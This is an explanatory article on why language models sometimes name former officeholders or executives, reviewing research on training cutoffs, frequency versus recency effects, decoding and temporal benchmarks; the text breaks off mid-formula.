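# Why language models name earlier officeholders and executives: frequency against recency

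## What can go wrong when a model is asked who holds an office?

A large language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far, and the software around it outputs one of those words. Developers set the model's internal numbers, called weights, by training it to predict the next word across an enormous collection of documents, and it learns facts as a by-product. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of a model that can learn a fact about a historical author by predicting the end of a sentence stating that Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own*. Models learn who leads a government or runs a company in the same way, but those facts stop being true when someone else takes over.

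When a user asks who holds an office, a model sometimes names a person who has left it. Often this is because the change came after the training data ended, so the model had no text about the successor to learn from. Sometimes, though, the person left before the data ended, which is more puzzling because the same data probably named the successor too. One proposed explanation is that the model gives the name that appeared most often in the data, which tends to be the name of someone who held the office for a long time.

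Training documents come from many different years, so a collection can hold a newspaper profile from 2011, a company filing from 2016 and an encyclopedia entry from 2023, each stating in the present tense who runs the same firm. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021) points out that training generally ignores the metadata that record a document's date. Some pages give a date in their text, but training doesn't require the model to connect that date to the claims on the page. In the paper's example, some text places LeBron James at the Cavaliers and some at the Lakers, and the conflict can average out into low confidence in either team. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) hypothesises that trained models have a "chaotic sense of time", with no settled way of choosing among the versions of a fact that they have learned.

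Zhao and colleagues give every possible answer a start and end date, and count it as correct only if the question is asked between those dates. The question itself adds a difficulty, because "Who is the chief executive of X?" contains no date. A human reader assumes it means today, but unless the surrounding software puts the current date into a model's input, "is" could refer to any of the years the model's training text came from.

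### Four holders of one office

Suppose A was a company's chief executive from 2008 to 2020, B from 2020 to 2022 and C from 2022 to 2025, and D has held the post since 2025. Every handover took place on 1 January. The model's training data runs to the end of 2023. A user asks in 2026 who the chief executive is, so the correct answer is D.

An *office* here is any post with one holder at a time, such as head of state, chief executive or head coach. Its *holder timeline* is the dated list of everyone who has held it. Researchers usually take these timelines from Wikidata, Wikipedia's free companion database, which stores facts in structured form, often with start and end dates. Dhingra and colleagues, for instance, took a November 2020 snapshot of Wikidata, picked out facts that had changed over time, and wrote a separate query for each year.

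The *training cutoff* is the latest date represented in a model's training data, as its developer reports it. Here that is the end of 2023, which makes C the *holder at cutoff*. Every name the model might give then has a place:

| Name given | In office | Years in office before the cutoff | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2008–2020 | 12 | earlier-holder answer |
| B | 2020–2022 | 2 | earlier-holder answer |
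| C | 2022–2025 | 2 | cutoff-stale answer |
| D | since 2025 | 0 | correct answer |
| E | never | 0 | fabricated answer |

A *cutoff-stale answer* names the person who held the office at the training cutoff but has since been replaced. C is wrong in 2026, but a careful reader of all the training text would have given that name. An *earlier-holder answer* names someone who had left the office before the training cutoff, and that reader would not have given it. A *fabricated answer* names someone who never held the office. E could be a real person, such as the company's finance director. Published schemes for classifying errors differ in where they draw these lines.

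A and B are both out of date, but they point to different causes. If the model's knowledge of the company lags behind its cutoff by a year or two, the expected error is B, the holder just before C. If the model favours the name that appears in the most text, the expected error is A. Offices with only two holders before the cutoff often don't help to separate these explanations, because the previous holder may well be the longest-serving one too.

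*Tenure*, the time a person spends in office, is also only a rough guide to *mention count*, which is how often the training text links that person to the office. The frequency explanation depends on mention count. Twelve years of ordinary business news would normally give A the highest count, but if B's two years included an accounting scandal that filled the newspapers for months, B could overtake A despite serving a sixth as long. *Frequency bias* is a tendency to name the holder with the highest mention count rather than the latest one, so a model with this bias would then tend to name B. Anyone can read tenure off a holder timeline, but counting mentions requires access to the training text, which many developers do not release.

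### When a model's knowledge ends

Real cutoffs are less exact than the end-of-2023 cutoff in the example. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) distinguish the cutoff that a developer reports from the *effective cutoff*, the date that a model's knowledge of a given source or topic matches. To estimate it, they measured each model's perplexity, a score that is low when a model predicts a text well, on monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023. The month with the lowest perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

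Models trained on the Pile, an open dataset containing a Wikipedia copy from March 2020, best matched Wikipedia versions from that month, as the documentation would suggest. RedPajamas, a group of open models, best matched versions from 2019, even though their training data included a Wikipedia copy from 2023. Cheng and colleagues attribute this largely to old copies of Wikipedia pages in web crawls.

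This makes A and B harder to interpret. If the effective cutoff for pages about the company were mid-2021, B would be the expected answer, whatever the reported cutoff. For A to be the expected answer, the effective cutoff would have to be before 2020, about four years earlier than reported. That is a large gap, but the one in RedPajamas is nearly as large. The explanations also overlap, because the old copies that make the effective cutoff earlier also add to A's mention count. A is therefore better evidence for frequency bias than B, but it isn't conclusive on its own.

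*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) estimated cutoffs by asking a range of models 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025 and finding the dates at which the quality of the answers dropped. For Grok-4, from xAI, the drop came in late 2024, close to the declared cutoff of November 2024. For GPT-OSS-120B, from OpenAI, it came in September 2023, ten months before the declared cutoff of July 2024. Claude Sonnet 4, from Anthropic, had two drops. Its average score, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 1.25 until February 2023, then 0.93 until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Some of this may reflect training to decline questions rather than missing text, because refusals rose at the same points, from 29% to 47% and then to 95%. When asked for their own cutoffs, Grok-4 gave November 2023 and GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, both earlier than the declared and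 estimated dates.

Some developers acknowledge the distinction between a training cutoff and an effective one. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists both a training data cutoff and a "reliable knowledge cutoff". For Claude Sonnet 4.5, these are July 2025 and January 2025, and the January date is closer to the developer's own estimate of an effective cutoff. The gap varies by model, and a spring 2026 version of the page gives January 2026 as both dates for Claude Opus 4.7. These dates apply to a model's knowledge as a whole, and its knowledge of an obscure office can lag further. Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* describes knowledge as solid on frequent topics and thin on rare or recent ones, and a new chief executive at a small firm is both a rare topic and a recent one.

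### From probabilities to one name

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token *v* that could come next it computes a score *z*, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P(v \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u)}$$

Training adjusts the weights so that the tokens which actually followed in the training text become as probable as possible. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, shows that this amounts to fitting the next-token probabilities for all contexts at once, each weighted by how often the context occurs. It is easy to see what that could do to an office. Suppose that the words "The chief executive of X is" appear 100 times in the training text, followed by A 60 times, by B 15 times and by C 25 times. For these sentences alone, training maximises

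$$60\log p_A + 15\log p_B + 25\log p_C$$

and the best fit is simply the observed shares: 0.60, 0.15 and 0.25. The dates of the sentences appear nowhere in the sum. High probability, as Aboulalaâ puts it, means "typical, not correct".

Models do more than store such tallies, which alone would lead almost directly to frequency bias. They form similar internal representations of contexts that have similar continuations, so what a model learns in one context carries over to others. A report of A's retirement can therefore, in principle, lower A's probability in a sentence that does not mention retirement. Experiments would have to show whether this is enough to put C ahead.

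The software builds an answer from the model's probabilities one token at a time. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*. "Charles" is very likely as the first token, and once the software has added it to the text, "Darwin" becomes the most probable next token. The probabilities can be closer in the four-holder example. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.40, C 0.35 and B 0.15, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other names, assuming for simplicity that each name is one token. If the software draws a name at random according to these probabilities, about 40 of every hundred users will see A and about 35 will see C.

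Many systems and most tests of factual recall choose tokens less randomly. Under *greedy decoding*, the software always takes the likeliest token, so the same prompt always leads to the same choice, as *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) explains. *Reframing Data Value for Large Language Models Through the Lens of Plausibility* (2024) describes this as drawing from an altered distribution in which the top token has a probability of 1. All hundred users would then get A, even though it leads by only five percentage points. The software can also reduce randomness without removing it by lowering the *temperature*, a number that divides every score before the softmax is applied. At a temperature of 1, A is 1.14 times as likely as C. At 0.5 the ratio is 1.31, and at 0.1 it is 3.8.

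A model that answers A every single time may therefore have C only just behind, and a small change to the prompt could reverse the order. One such change is a *date cue*, words that fix a time, such as "As of 2023". Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, build a definition on it. A model shows *parametric temporal conflict* when it can produce the newer name if the prompt contains a date cue but prefers the older name without one. ("Parametric" refers to the model's parameters, another word for its weights.) Formally, two conditions have to hold together:

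$$P(\text{older} \mid \text{question}) > P(\text{newer} \mid \text{question})$$

$$P(\text{newer} \mid \text{question, date cue}) \gg P(\text{older} \mid \text{question, date cue})$$

In the example, the model would rank A above C for the plain question and C well above A for "As of 2023, who was the chief executive of X?". D cannot be the newer name in such a conflict, because the training data ended before D took over. Hossain and colleagues also suggest that the older name might rank higher because it has appeared more often in the training text. They call this the frequency-recency hypothesis and say they test it only indirectly, by comparing models of different sizes and families.

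When a model names someone who left the post before its training cutoff, does frequency outweigh recency, so that the model names A instead of C, and names A more often than B? And what can we infer about the cause of the error when the model gives a former holder's name? The model may never have learned about C, or it may have learned about C but ranked A higher. It may also have guessed a prominent name connected with the company, which happened to belong to a former head.

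## Do models name earlier holders even when the change came before their cutoff?

Older models did. Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, tended to give answers about three years older than its training cutoff, and other models of that period missed changes that happened well before their training data ended. Models from 2024 and 2025 do better in some tests, at least when the question contains a date. It is hard to establish exactly how often models name an earlier holder, because a test needs an office that changed hands before the cutoff, a question without a date, and a record of which former holder the model named. Hossain and colleagues built an 8,746-pair benchmark for conflicts of this kind, but the broader surveys of models each lack at least one of these elements.

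### Llama 2 and the answers of 2019

Zhao and colleagues made the best-known measurement of the lag. They collected 17,932 Wikipedia tables covering every year from 2010 to 2023, used GPT-4 to turn the columns into questions, and kept only questions with at least five different answers since 2000. This left 20,148 questions, each with dated answers. They checked 200 by hand and found 185 correct.

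They then asked several models 9,000 of the questions without mentioning a year, and scored each reply against the right answer for every year from 2000 to 2023. The score, called F1, runs from 0 when two answers share no words to 100 when they match completely. Llama 2's training data ended in September 2022, but its replies best matched the answers for 2019.

The largest version of Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, scored 17.2 against the answers for 2022. Part of that year fell after the cutoff, but the model scored only 19.8 for 2021, which its training data should have covered in full. When Zhao and colleagues scored each reply against whichever year's answer it matched best, the score rose to 55.9. Many of the wrong replies had therefore been right at some time, although taking the best of up to 24 comparisons also raises the score by chance.

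A low score for 2022 could mean that the model had never learned the newer answers. To test this, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the model, continuing its training on 5,000 questions paired with their 2022 answers, again with no date in the wording. Its 2022 score on the test questions rose 62%, from 17.2 to 27.9. The test questions came from different Wikipedia pages, so the model could hardly have learned their answers during fine-tuning. The gain was also no larger for test questions that resembled the training ones.

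Practice with the question format doesn't explain the gain either, because fine-tuning on similar questions with answers from random years did not shift the model towards the present, and fine-tuning on Natural Questions, an older general question set, shifted it towards 2017. Llama 2 had probably learned many of the 2022 answers but ranked others higher. A prompt containing the year and five worked examples did almost as well as fine-tuning, scoring 27.4. Both scores are only about half of the best-match score, which means that much of the newer information was either missing from the model or inaccessible.

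Fine-tuning also raised the 2022 scores of the smaller Llama 2 versions, from 10.4 to 17.6 for the 7-billion-parameter version and from 13.0 to 20.5 for the 13-billion one. The gain was larger on popular topics, which the model would have had more chances to learn.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the cause is too little training text from the last years before the cutoff. Of six target years between 2010 and 2023, 2019 was also the easiest to fine-tune Llama 2 towards, which fits this explanation. However, they had no access to the training data, so they couldn't check whether it contained any particular fact. An effective cutoff well before September 2022 would produce much the same pattern.

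Long tenure cannot be the cause. The questions average 15.6 different answers over 21.5 years, so a typical answer lasted about 1.4 years. In the four-holder example, a model with a three-year lag would name B rather than the long-serving A.

The 2019 peak is also less precise than it looks. *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering* (2025) notes that answers in this dataset can differ by a single token between years, and that Llama 2 models had low recall on it. Because F1 is based on shared words, a reply that was right in 2019 can also get partial credit for 2022. The paper also uses a separate dataset of heads of government in more than 175 countries from 1945 to 2020, where the answers are easier to tell apart.

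### Is the lag general?

Models from the same period also did worse on the most recent years when the question named a year. In *Temporal Blind Spots in Large Language Models*, Wallat, Jatowt and Anand (2024) asked questions such as which team Cristiano Ronaldo played for in 2020. They adapted these from yearly queries that Dhingra and colleagues had drawn from Wikidata, which covered 2010 to 2020 and included heads of government and footballers' clubs. Accuracy rose with the year asked about, peaked at 2015 or 2017, and then fell, although the models' training data ran to 2021 or later.

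Wallat and colleagues also estimated how often a model failed to follow the most recent change in a fact. The rate was 9.2% for RedPajama-7B, 12.7% for Alpaca-7B and 18.8% for OpenAI's text-davinci-003. All of these changes had happened by 2020, before the models' cutoffs. Alpaca-7B, for instance, placed the American footballer Tom Brady at the New England Patriots in 2020, the year he left them after two decades.

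Those rates are the closest the older literature comes to a count of earlier-holder answers, but they mix offices with sports clubs. A much more common fault was to give the same answer whatever year the question named, which happened for 62.5% of the facts put to text-davinci-003 and 66.9% of those put to RedPajama-7B. A model that does this will sometimes name a former holder even if it has no bias towards the past.

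Other evidence suggests that a model's facts can be out of date even when the year it treats as the present is close to its training cutoff. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) uses a model's verb tenses to estimate that year. Across 13 open models, the estimate was on average 0.85 years from the training cutoff, compared with 2.71 years for estimates based on perplexity, the method that Cheng and colleagues used on old versions of Wikipedia pages. For OLMo-7B, whose data ended in early 2023, the verb-tense estimate was 2022 and the perplexity estimate was early 2020.

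Some models also handle a change of officeholder well. In *Time Awareness in Large Language Models*, Herel, Mikolov and colleagues (2024) placed different dates in front of two sentences, one stating that Donald Trump was the US president and the other that Joe Biden was. For dates in Trump's first term and in Biden's term, Llama 3.2 3B, a small model whose training data ended in 2023, gave a higher probability to the sentence naming the president at the time. The presidency is an easy case, because few offices receive as much coverage. Herel and colleagues also tested whether models could recall the years of some 8,000 news events from 2018 to 2024. The two versions of Llama 3.2 3B chose the correct year only 33% and 41% of the time, and the best model, Gemma 2 27B, reached 55%.

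### Heads of state and company executives

In *EvolveBench*, Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on facts that had changed over time. They took most of the facts from Wikidata, updated them to the end of 2024, and asked who held a position on a given date or during a given period, such as Apple's chief executive on 1 January 1998. An answer counted as correct only if it matched exactly.

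The models averaged about 80% on heads of state, 56% on companies, 43% on athletes and 26% on other organisations. Zhu, Liao and colleagues attribute this to the fact that many public sources record who led a country and when, but few give dates for matters such as changes in company personnel. Results for heads of state therefore don't reliably predict results for chief executives.

For five of the models, they also published scores for a random date from the past and for 31 December 2024, the end of the benchmark's timeline.

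| Model | Correct for a random past date | Correct for 31 December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.0% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55.5% | 54.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.4% | 53.1% |
| Phi-4 | 47.8% | 51.0% |

The right-hand column is not well below the left, as it would be if these models strongly favoured earlier holders, and for three of the five it is higher. GPT-4o answered 29.5% of the questions about the end of 2024 wrongly, so it can have named an earlier holder for at most that share. The true share is probably lower, because OpenAI gives October 2023 as GPT-4o's cutoff and some of the wrong answers would have been cutoff-stale. For Phi-4 the limit is 49%, so its share could be much higher.

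This is good evidence that large models from 2024 usually gave the latest holder when the question supplied a date. It doesn't show what they would have done without a date. A random past date can also fall in a period with little text, and low scores there could hide a lag in recent years. Zhu, Liao and colleagues did not separate changes before each model's cutoff from those after it.

On the questions about past dates, GPT-4o gave a value from the same timeline but a different date in 14.4% of cases, and an unrelated answer in 13.6%. For Phi-4, the figures were 27.6% and 24.6%. Even in the strongest model tested, about half of the errors named a real holder from the wrong time, though that person could have served before or after the date in question.

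DyKnow, a 2024 benchmark by Mousavi and colleagues, contains undated prompts such as "The president of Italy is" and labels each answer correct, outdated or incorrect. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) compares these labels with human judgements of 1,000 answers from eight models. On a scale where 1 means full agreement, the "outdated" label scored 0.73, rising to 0.91 when the models also had to state when the holder's term began. DyKnow compares answers with the current state of the world, so an outdated answer may be either a cutoff-stale answer or an earlier-holder one.

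Telling whether a fact changed before or after the training cutoff requires at least one more date. *EvoWiki* (2024) compares Wikidata at a starting date, at the training cutoff and at the present. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further by matching each answer to a full timeline of who held the position.

### Nostalgia bias and knowledge of the news

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, called a model's over-reliance on older data *nostalgia bias* and too much emphasis on what is new *neophilia bias*. To measure both biases, they used forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known, such as which range President Biden's approval rating would fall into on a particular day. They compared each model's accuracy on questions that closed in the 20 months before its release with its accuracy on older ones.

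Nostalgia, meaning better performance on older questions than on recent ones, was far more common than the reverse. Of 30 models, 21 did significantly better on questions from 60 to 80 months before their release than on the most recent group. On questions from 20 to 40 months before release, 13 did significantly better than on the most recent group, and two, Pythia-12B and Mistral-7B, did significantly worse.

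There are two problems with applying this to officeholders. An approval rating on a given day has no former holder, so a wrong answer cannot be an outdated name. The comparison also treats a model's release date as its cutoff, but as Pęzik and colleagues point out, the release date is only the latest the cutoff could be. Llama 3.1, for example, came out in July 2024 with training data that ended in December 2023. With that gap, about seven of the 20 "recent" months fall after the training data ended, and a model with no bias towards the past would still appear to have one. The gap doesn't explain the stronger result in the oldest group, though those questions may have been easier.

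Pęzik and colleagues avoided this problem in *LLMLagBench* by estimating each cutoff from the model's answers. Several of the models they tested showed no sign of a multi-year lag. Grok-4 averaged 1.67 out of 2 on questions about news from the start of 2021 until November 2024, and Grok-3 averaged 1.61 until December 2024. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 1.47 until June 2024, Google's declared cutoff for the model.

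Other models weakened much sooner. At least eleven, from nine developers, had a first drop in February 2023 and a second between September 2023 and January 2025. Google's Gemma 3 27B, for instance, went from 1.11 to 0.88 at the first drop and to 0.13 at the second, in May 2024. Pęzik and colleagues think that double drops may reflect separate phases of training. But nine developers are unlikely to have ended a phase in the same month, so the cause of the first drop may be something the models share, such as public web data, or a change in the questions. Harder questions are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Grok-3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had no drop in February 2023.

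These results concern missing knowledge. Most news events have no older answer for a model to give instead, and the prompt instructed models to write "I don't know" when unsure. So a news test like this one would not detect a model that had learned about a handover but still named the previous chief executive.

### Which models have researchers tested?

The larger surveys cover a wide range of model sizes, but the questions put to the newest models are the least like a plain question about who holds an office.

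| Study | Newest models | Size in parameters | Subject | Date in the question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 2, ChatGPT | 7 to 70 billion for Llama 2 | facts from Wikipedia tables | no |
| Wallat and colleagues | text-davinci-003, RedPajama | 3 to 175 billion | heads of government, sports clubs and others | yes |
| Herel and colleagues | Llama 3.2, Phi-4 | 1 to 72 billion | news events, the US presidency | yes |
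| Zhu, Liao and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 | 7 to 72 billion for open models | countries, companies, athletes, organisations | yes |
| Zhu, Chen and colleagues (bias test) | Command R+, Qwen1.5 | 1 to over 100 billion | forecasting questions | usually |
| Pęzik and colleagues | Grok-4, Kimi K2 | 4 billion to 1 trillion | news events | often |

The newest models in the table tested on heads of state and company executives date from 2024, and all their questions included dates. The undated results come from Llama 2 and its contemporaries. Grok-4 and Kimi K2, from 2025, were tested only on news questions. None of the six studies covers a model from 2026, so Llama 2's three-year lag and GPT-4o's better results don't show how current systems perform.

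Newer benchmarks address the question more directly. *ViAdminShift* (2026), which tests knowledge of Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, describes a 2026 benchmark called WikiRecentChanges that pairs changed facts with stable ones. The paper also reports that in evolveQA (Nakshatri et al., 2025), models often chose the current answer from a list but gave an outdated one when they had to produce the answer themselves. Multiple-choice scores can therefore make a model look more up to date than it would to someone who asks it who holds an office.

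## Is the name given the longest-serving or the most-mentioned one?

The published examples suggest that models do not simply name whoever served longest, but the examples are few, and the researchers who collected them did not count how often each person was mentioned. The most direct evidence comes from Dhingra and colleagues, who trained similar models with and without dates. Other researchers have counted how often facts occur in training text and found that models recall frequent facts better. But they scored each fact against a single right answer, so they did not measure whether models favor a former holder over the latest one.

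### Training with and without a year label

Dhingra and colleagues worked with T5, an open Google model that fills gaps in text. They took a million news articles for each year from 2010 to 2018, hid names and dates in the sentences, and trained the model to restore them. One version, Uniform, received the sentences alone. Another, Temporal, received the same sentences with a label such as "year: 2014" in front. For comparison, they trained Yearly, a set of nine models, each trained on a single year's articles.

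They tested all three on TempLAMA, the set of yearly Wikidata queries that Wallat and colleagues later adapted. Its 50,310 fill-in-the-gap queries cover nine relations, including head of government, sports team, head coach, chairperson, employer and political party. They trained the models on some of the queries to teach them the format. None of the people or organisations in those queries appeared in the test, so the models must have learned the tested facts from the news or from T5's original training.

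| Version | Information about the year | F1 for 2010–2018 | F1 for 2019–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | none | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| Yearly | a separate model for each year | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| Temporal | a label on each sentence | 29.6 | 22.2 |

The label added only 1.5 points for the years the news articles covered, and all three scores were low, so most of the errors must have had other causes. The benefit also depended on model size. Averaged over 2010 to 2020, the label made no real difference to a model with 110 million parameters (20.7 without it, 20.5 with it), but raised the score of one with 11 billion from 28.4 to 30.5.

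Dhingra and colleagues found a clearer difference when they grouped the queries by how long each answer had stayed valid. Uniform did better than the Yearly models on long-lasting answers and worse on answers valid for less than five years. Frequency bias would produce this pattern, since long tenure usually brings more mentions, but a model could also show it without favouring the most-mentioned name.

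### One answer for every year

Without a date, the query about 2012 and the query about 2017 are identical, so under greedy decoding a model gives the same name for both.

In the four-holder example, the training data covers 16 years of the company's history, from 2008 to 2023. On a test with one question per year, a model that always names A would get 12 of 16 right, while one that always names C would get two. A is the best single answer for that test, even though A does not run the company at the cutoff.

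Training rewards a model for predicting text, and some years produce much more text than others. Suppose A is chief executive for 12 years and is named in 100 articles a year. B then serves for two years and is named in 900 articles a year because of an accounting scandal, and C has served for two years and is named in 150 a year. The totals are 1,200 articles for A, 1,800 for B and 300 for C. If the model matched these proportions, it would give A a probability of 36%, B 55% and C 9%, so its most likely answer would be B, even though A served longest.

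The TempLAMA result does not show whether an undated model prefers the longest-serving or the most-mentioned name. If two people hold an office one after the other over nine years, a model that picks one at random and always gives that name is right for about half of the yearly queries. With nine one-year holders, it is right for one in nine. A model therefore scores better on long-lasting answers even when it picks at random, because it has fewer names to choose from. Long-lasting answers also appear in articles from more years, which gives the model more chances to learn them. Separating the effect of mentions from that of tenure requires looking at the names the model gave.

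### What the Yellen answer shows

Dhingra and colleagues list ten queries that Temporal answered correctly and Uniform did not. One query was about the chair of the US Federal Reserve in 2019. Temporal answered Jerome Powell, and Uniform answered the earlier chair, Janet Yellen. Powell had taken over in February 2018, so nearly eleven months of the training articles came from his time in office.

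Yellen served a single four-year term as chair, from 2014 to 2018, while her predecessor, Ben Bernanke, served for eight years. Even within the period covered by the articles, Bernanke was in office about a month longer. A model that favored the longest-serving chair would have named Bernanke, and one that favored the most recent would have named Powell. Yellen may have had the most coverage, but a model whose knowledge lagged by a year would also have named her.

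Three other queries on the list concern offices with one holder at a time:

| Office | Name given by Uniform | Longest in office during 2010–2018 | In office at the end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair of the Federal Reserve | Janet Yellen | Ben Bernanke | Jerome Powell |
| Mayor of New York | Michael Bloomberg | Bill de Blasio | Bill de Blasio |
| Head coach of Real Madrid | Zinedine Zidane | José Mourinho | Santiago Solari |
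| UK prime minister | Theresa May | David Cameron | Theresa May |

Uniform never named the person who had held office longest during those nine years. Its answer that best supports tenure is Bloomberg, who was mayor for 12 years, but eight of those were before 2010. It named Theresa May, who had been prime minister for about two and a half years of the period, rather than Cameron, who had served more than six. May was also the most recent prime minister, so that answer is consistent with recency as well as heavy news coverage.

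Zidane was a world-famous player before he became a coach, which may have strengthened his link with the club. He also returned as coach in March 2019, a month before the date of the web text used to train T5 originally, so Uniform may have learned about his second spell.

The remaining six queries concern parties, employers, teams and the posts held by particular politicians. Across all ten, five of Uniform's wrong answers were out of date for the year in question and five were too new. For example, it gave Marissa Mayer's employer in 2011 as Yahoo, which she joined in 2012, instead of Google. This even split is hard to explain as a general preference for the past. Dhingra and colleagues describe Uniform as often choosing a "more common or newsworthy" answer from the training period, which would produce errors in both directions.

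The list contains only errors, which weakens the case against tenure. If Uniform had named Cameron for the UK, that answer would have been right for most of the yearly queries and unlikely to appear on the list. The list therefore probably omits cases in which the model named the longest-serving holder. A full set of Uniform's answers, with mention counts for each holder, would show how common those cases were.

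In another experiment, Dhingra and colleagues trained both models further on mixtures of articles from 2019 and from earlier years. With every mixture, Uniform improved on 2019 and got worse on 2010 to 2018. Temporal also learned the newer facts, but got only slightly worse on the older years when 2019 articles made up no more than 60% of the mixture. New answers seem to displace old ones when nothing in the text separates them by date. But the extra articles came at the end of training, so their timing may have contributed as well as their number.

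### Frequent facts without rival holders

There is much stronger evidence that frequency affects whether a model learns a fact at all. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo-7B, an open model whose training text, Dolma, is also public. They asked it about 1,197 facts, such as the capital of France, in 12 languages, and counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer. The logarithm of this count correlated at 0.93 with the probability that the model recalled the fact.

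Predictions for individual facts were less reliable. Liu and colleagues chose one frequency threshold per language and predicted that OLMo would recall every fact above it. They were right for 60% to 84% of facts, depending on the language. In English, a threshold of 108 documents gave 82% accuracy, but OLMo recalled about 80% of the English facts, so predicting that it would recall all of them would have been almost as accurate.

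Mentions are hard to count because text often refers to people and organisations indirectly. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) tagged the mentions of more than seven million people, places and other entities in English Wikipedia, including phrases such as "the team", and trained 12 small models on the text. The models' accuracy correlated more closely with the number of passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer than with Wikipedia page views or mentions of either one alone. But during training, the largest model forgot some facts that had appeared more than a thousand times and learned others from ten passages or fewer.

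Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, turned the relationship into a formula. They trained eight models of different designs on the same Wikipedia text and counted the sentences that contained both halves of each fact. If a fact occurs *x* times, their fitted probability of a right answer is

$$F(x) = 1 - \frac{0.88}{(1+x)^{\alpha}}$$

where a larger α means that a model learns more from each occurrence. For the best model, α was 0.12. That gives probabilities of 12% for a fact with no counted occurrences, 34% for one with ten, 49% for one with a hundred and 62% for one with a thousand. The curve is too low for the commonest facts, since the same model got 85% of those with at least 1,024 occurrences right.

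The formula uses only the count for the right answer. If 300 sentences link C to the company, the formula gives the model a 56% chance of naming C, whether A appears in 30 sentences or 3,000. If models have a frequency bias, A's count should matter too. Liu and colleagues likewise counted only the expected answer for each fact. Gottesman and colleagues chose Wikipedia partly because a snapshot from one date contains fewer contradictions, but this also makes the snapshot poorly suited to studying competition between old and new holders.

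One of Gottesman and colleagues' experiments did vary the counts of two rival answers. They put a false statement into the prompt, such as "The capital of France is Rome", and checked whether the model repeated it. The model did so most often when France and the true answer, Paris, had rarely appeared together. It also repeated the statement more often when France and Rome had rarely appeared together, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the model simply gave the answer mentioned more often.

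This may be because France and Rome appear together for many reasons that have nothing to do with capitals. The prompt also stated the false answer, so the test is quite different from a plain question about an office. Still, it is a reason not to treat every shared appearance as support for an answer. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) found that models fine-tuned on new facts tend to learn which words appear together instead of the fact that connects them. For a former chief executive, it could matter both how often text states that A runs the company and how often it mentions A and the company together.

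### Do competing answers make a model less certain?

As in the LeBron James example, conflicting text might leave a model less confident in any one answer. *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on three models with about 7 billion parameters each. The researchers drew ten answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same, and calculated semantic entropy, which is higher when a model's answers differ more in meaning. Entropy was slightly higher for changeable facts than for stable ones in Mistral and Qwen2, but slightly lower in Llama 2.

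They also expected changeable facts to be harder to override, and this difference was larger. When they gave Llama 2 a Wikipedia passage, sometimes with a substitute answer, it changed its answer to match the passage in 78% of cases for stable facts and 61% for changeable ones. The strongest of their five predictors was the number of edits to the fact on Wikidata, a stand-in for the number of versions in the training text. But all five together explained only 14% of the variation in how far a passage shifted the model's probabilities.

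Edit counts are a weak proxy for changes in the world. In the reproduction study *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026), 1,369 of the 2,495 changeable facts had an edit count of just two. Such edits may be corrections or changes of wording. Some of the questions also ask about things that do not change, such as who directed a film.

Dey and colleagues compared this dataset with MULAN, a 2024 benchmark by Fierro and colleagues that selects relations with one valid answer at a time. MULAN is closer to the case of officeholders, and its results better fit the idea that answers compete. On its changeable facts, Llama 2 had an F1 score of 17.0 and gave the first token of its answer an average probability of 0.18, compared with 42.6 and 0.36 on facts with a single permanent answer.

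Models' answers about changeable facts were easier to override than their answers about stable ones in MULAN, while the opposite was true in DYNAMICQA. Dey and colleagues reproduced both results with the original models, but when they tried three sizes of Gemma 3 on MULAN, only the middle size showed the original pattern. They also found that models were slightly more confident about changeable facts than stable ones in DYNAMICQA's data, the reverse of MULAN. Either effect could depend on how each benchmark's facts were chosen.

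Low confidence may also occur because the model never learned the fact well. Even when it comes from competition between names, a measure of overall uncertainty doesn't show whether the leading candidate is the latest holder, the longest-serving one or the most-mentioned one.

### Separating mentions, tenure and recency

A brief search of preprints turned up no study that predicts which holder a model names from mention count, tenure and recency together. Researchers could run one on an open model with a statistical method called conditional logit regression, which estimates how each characteristic of the candidates affects the choice among them. For office *i*, the probability that the model names holder *j* would be

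$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{\exp(\beta_m \log m_{ij} + \beta_t \log t_{ij} + \beta_r r_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(\beta_m \log m_{ik} + \beta_t \log t_{ik} + \beta_r r_{ik})}$$

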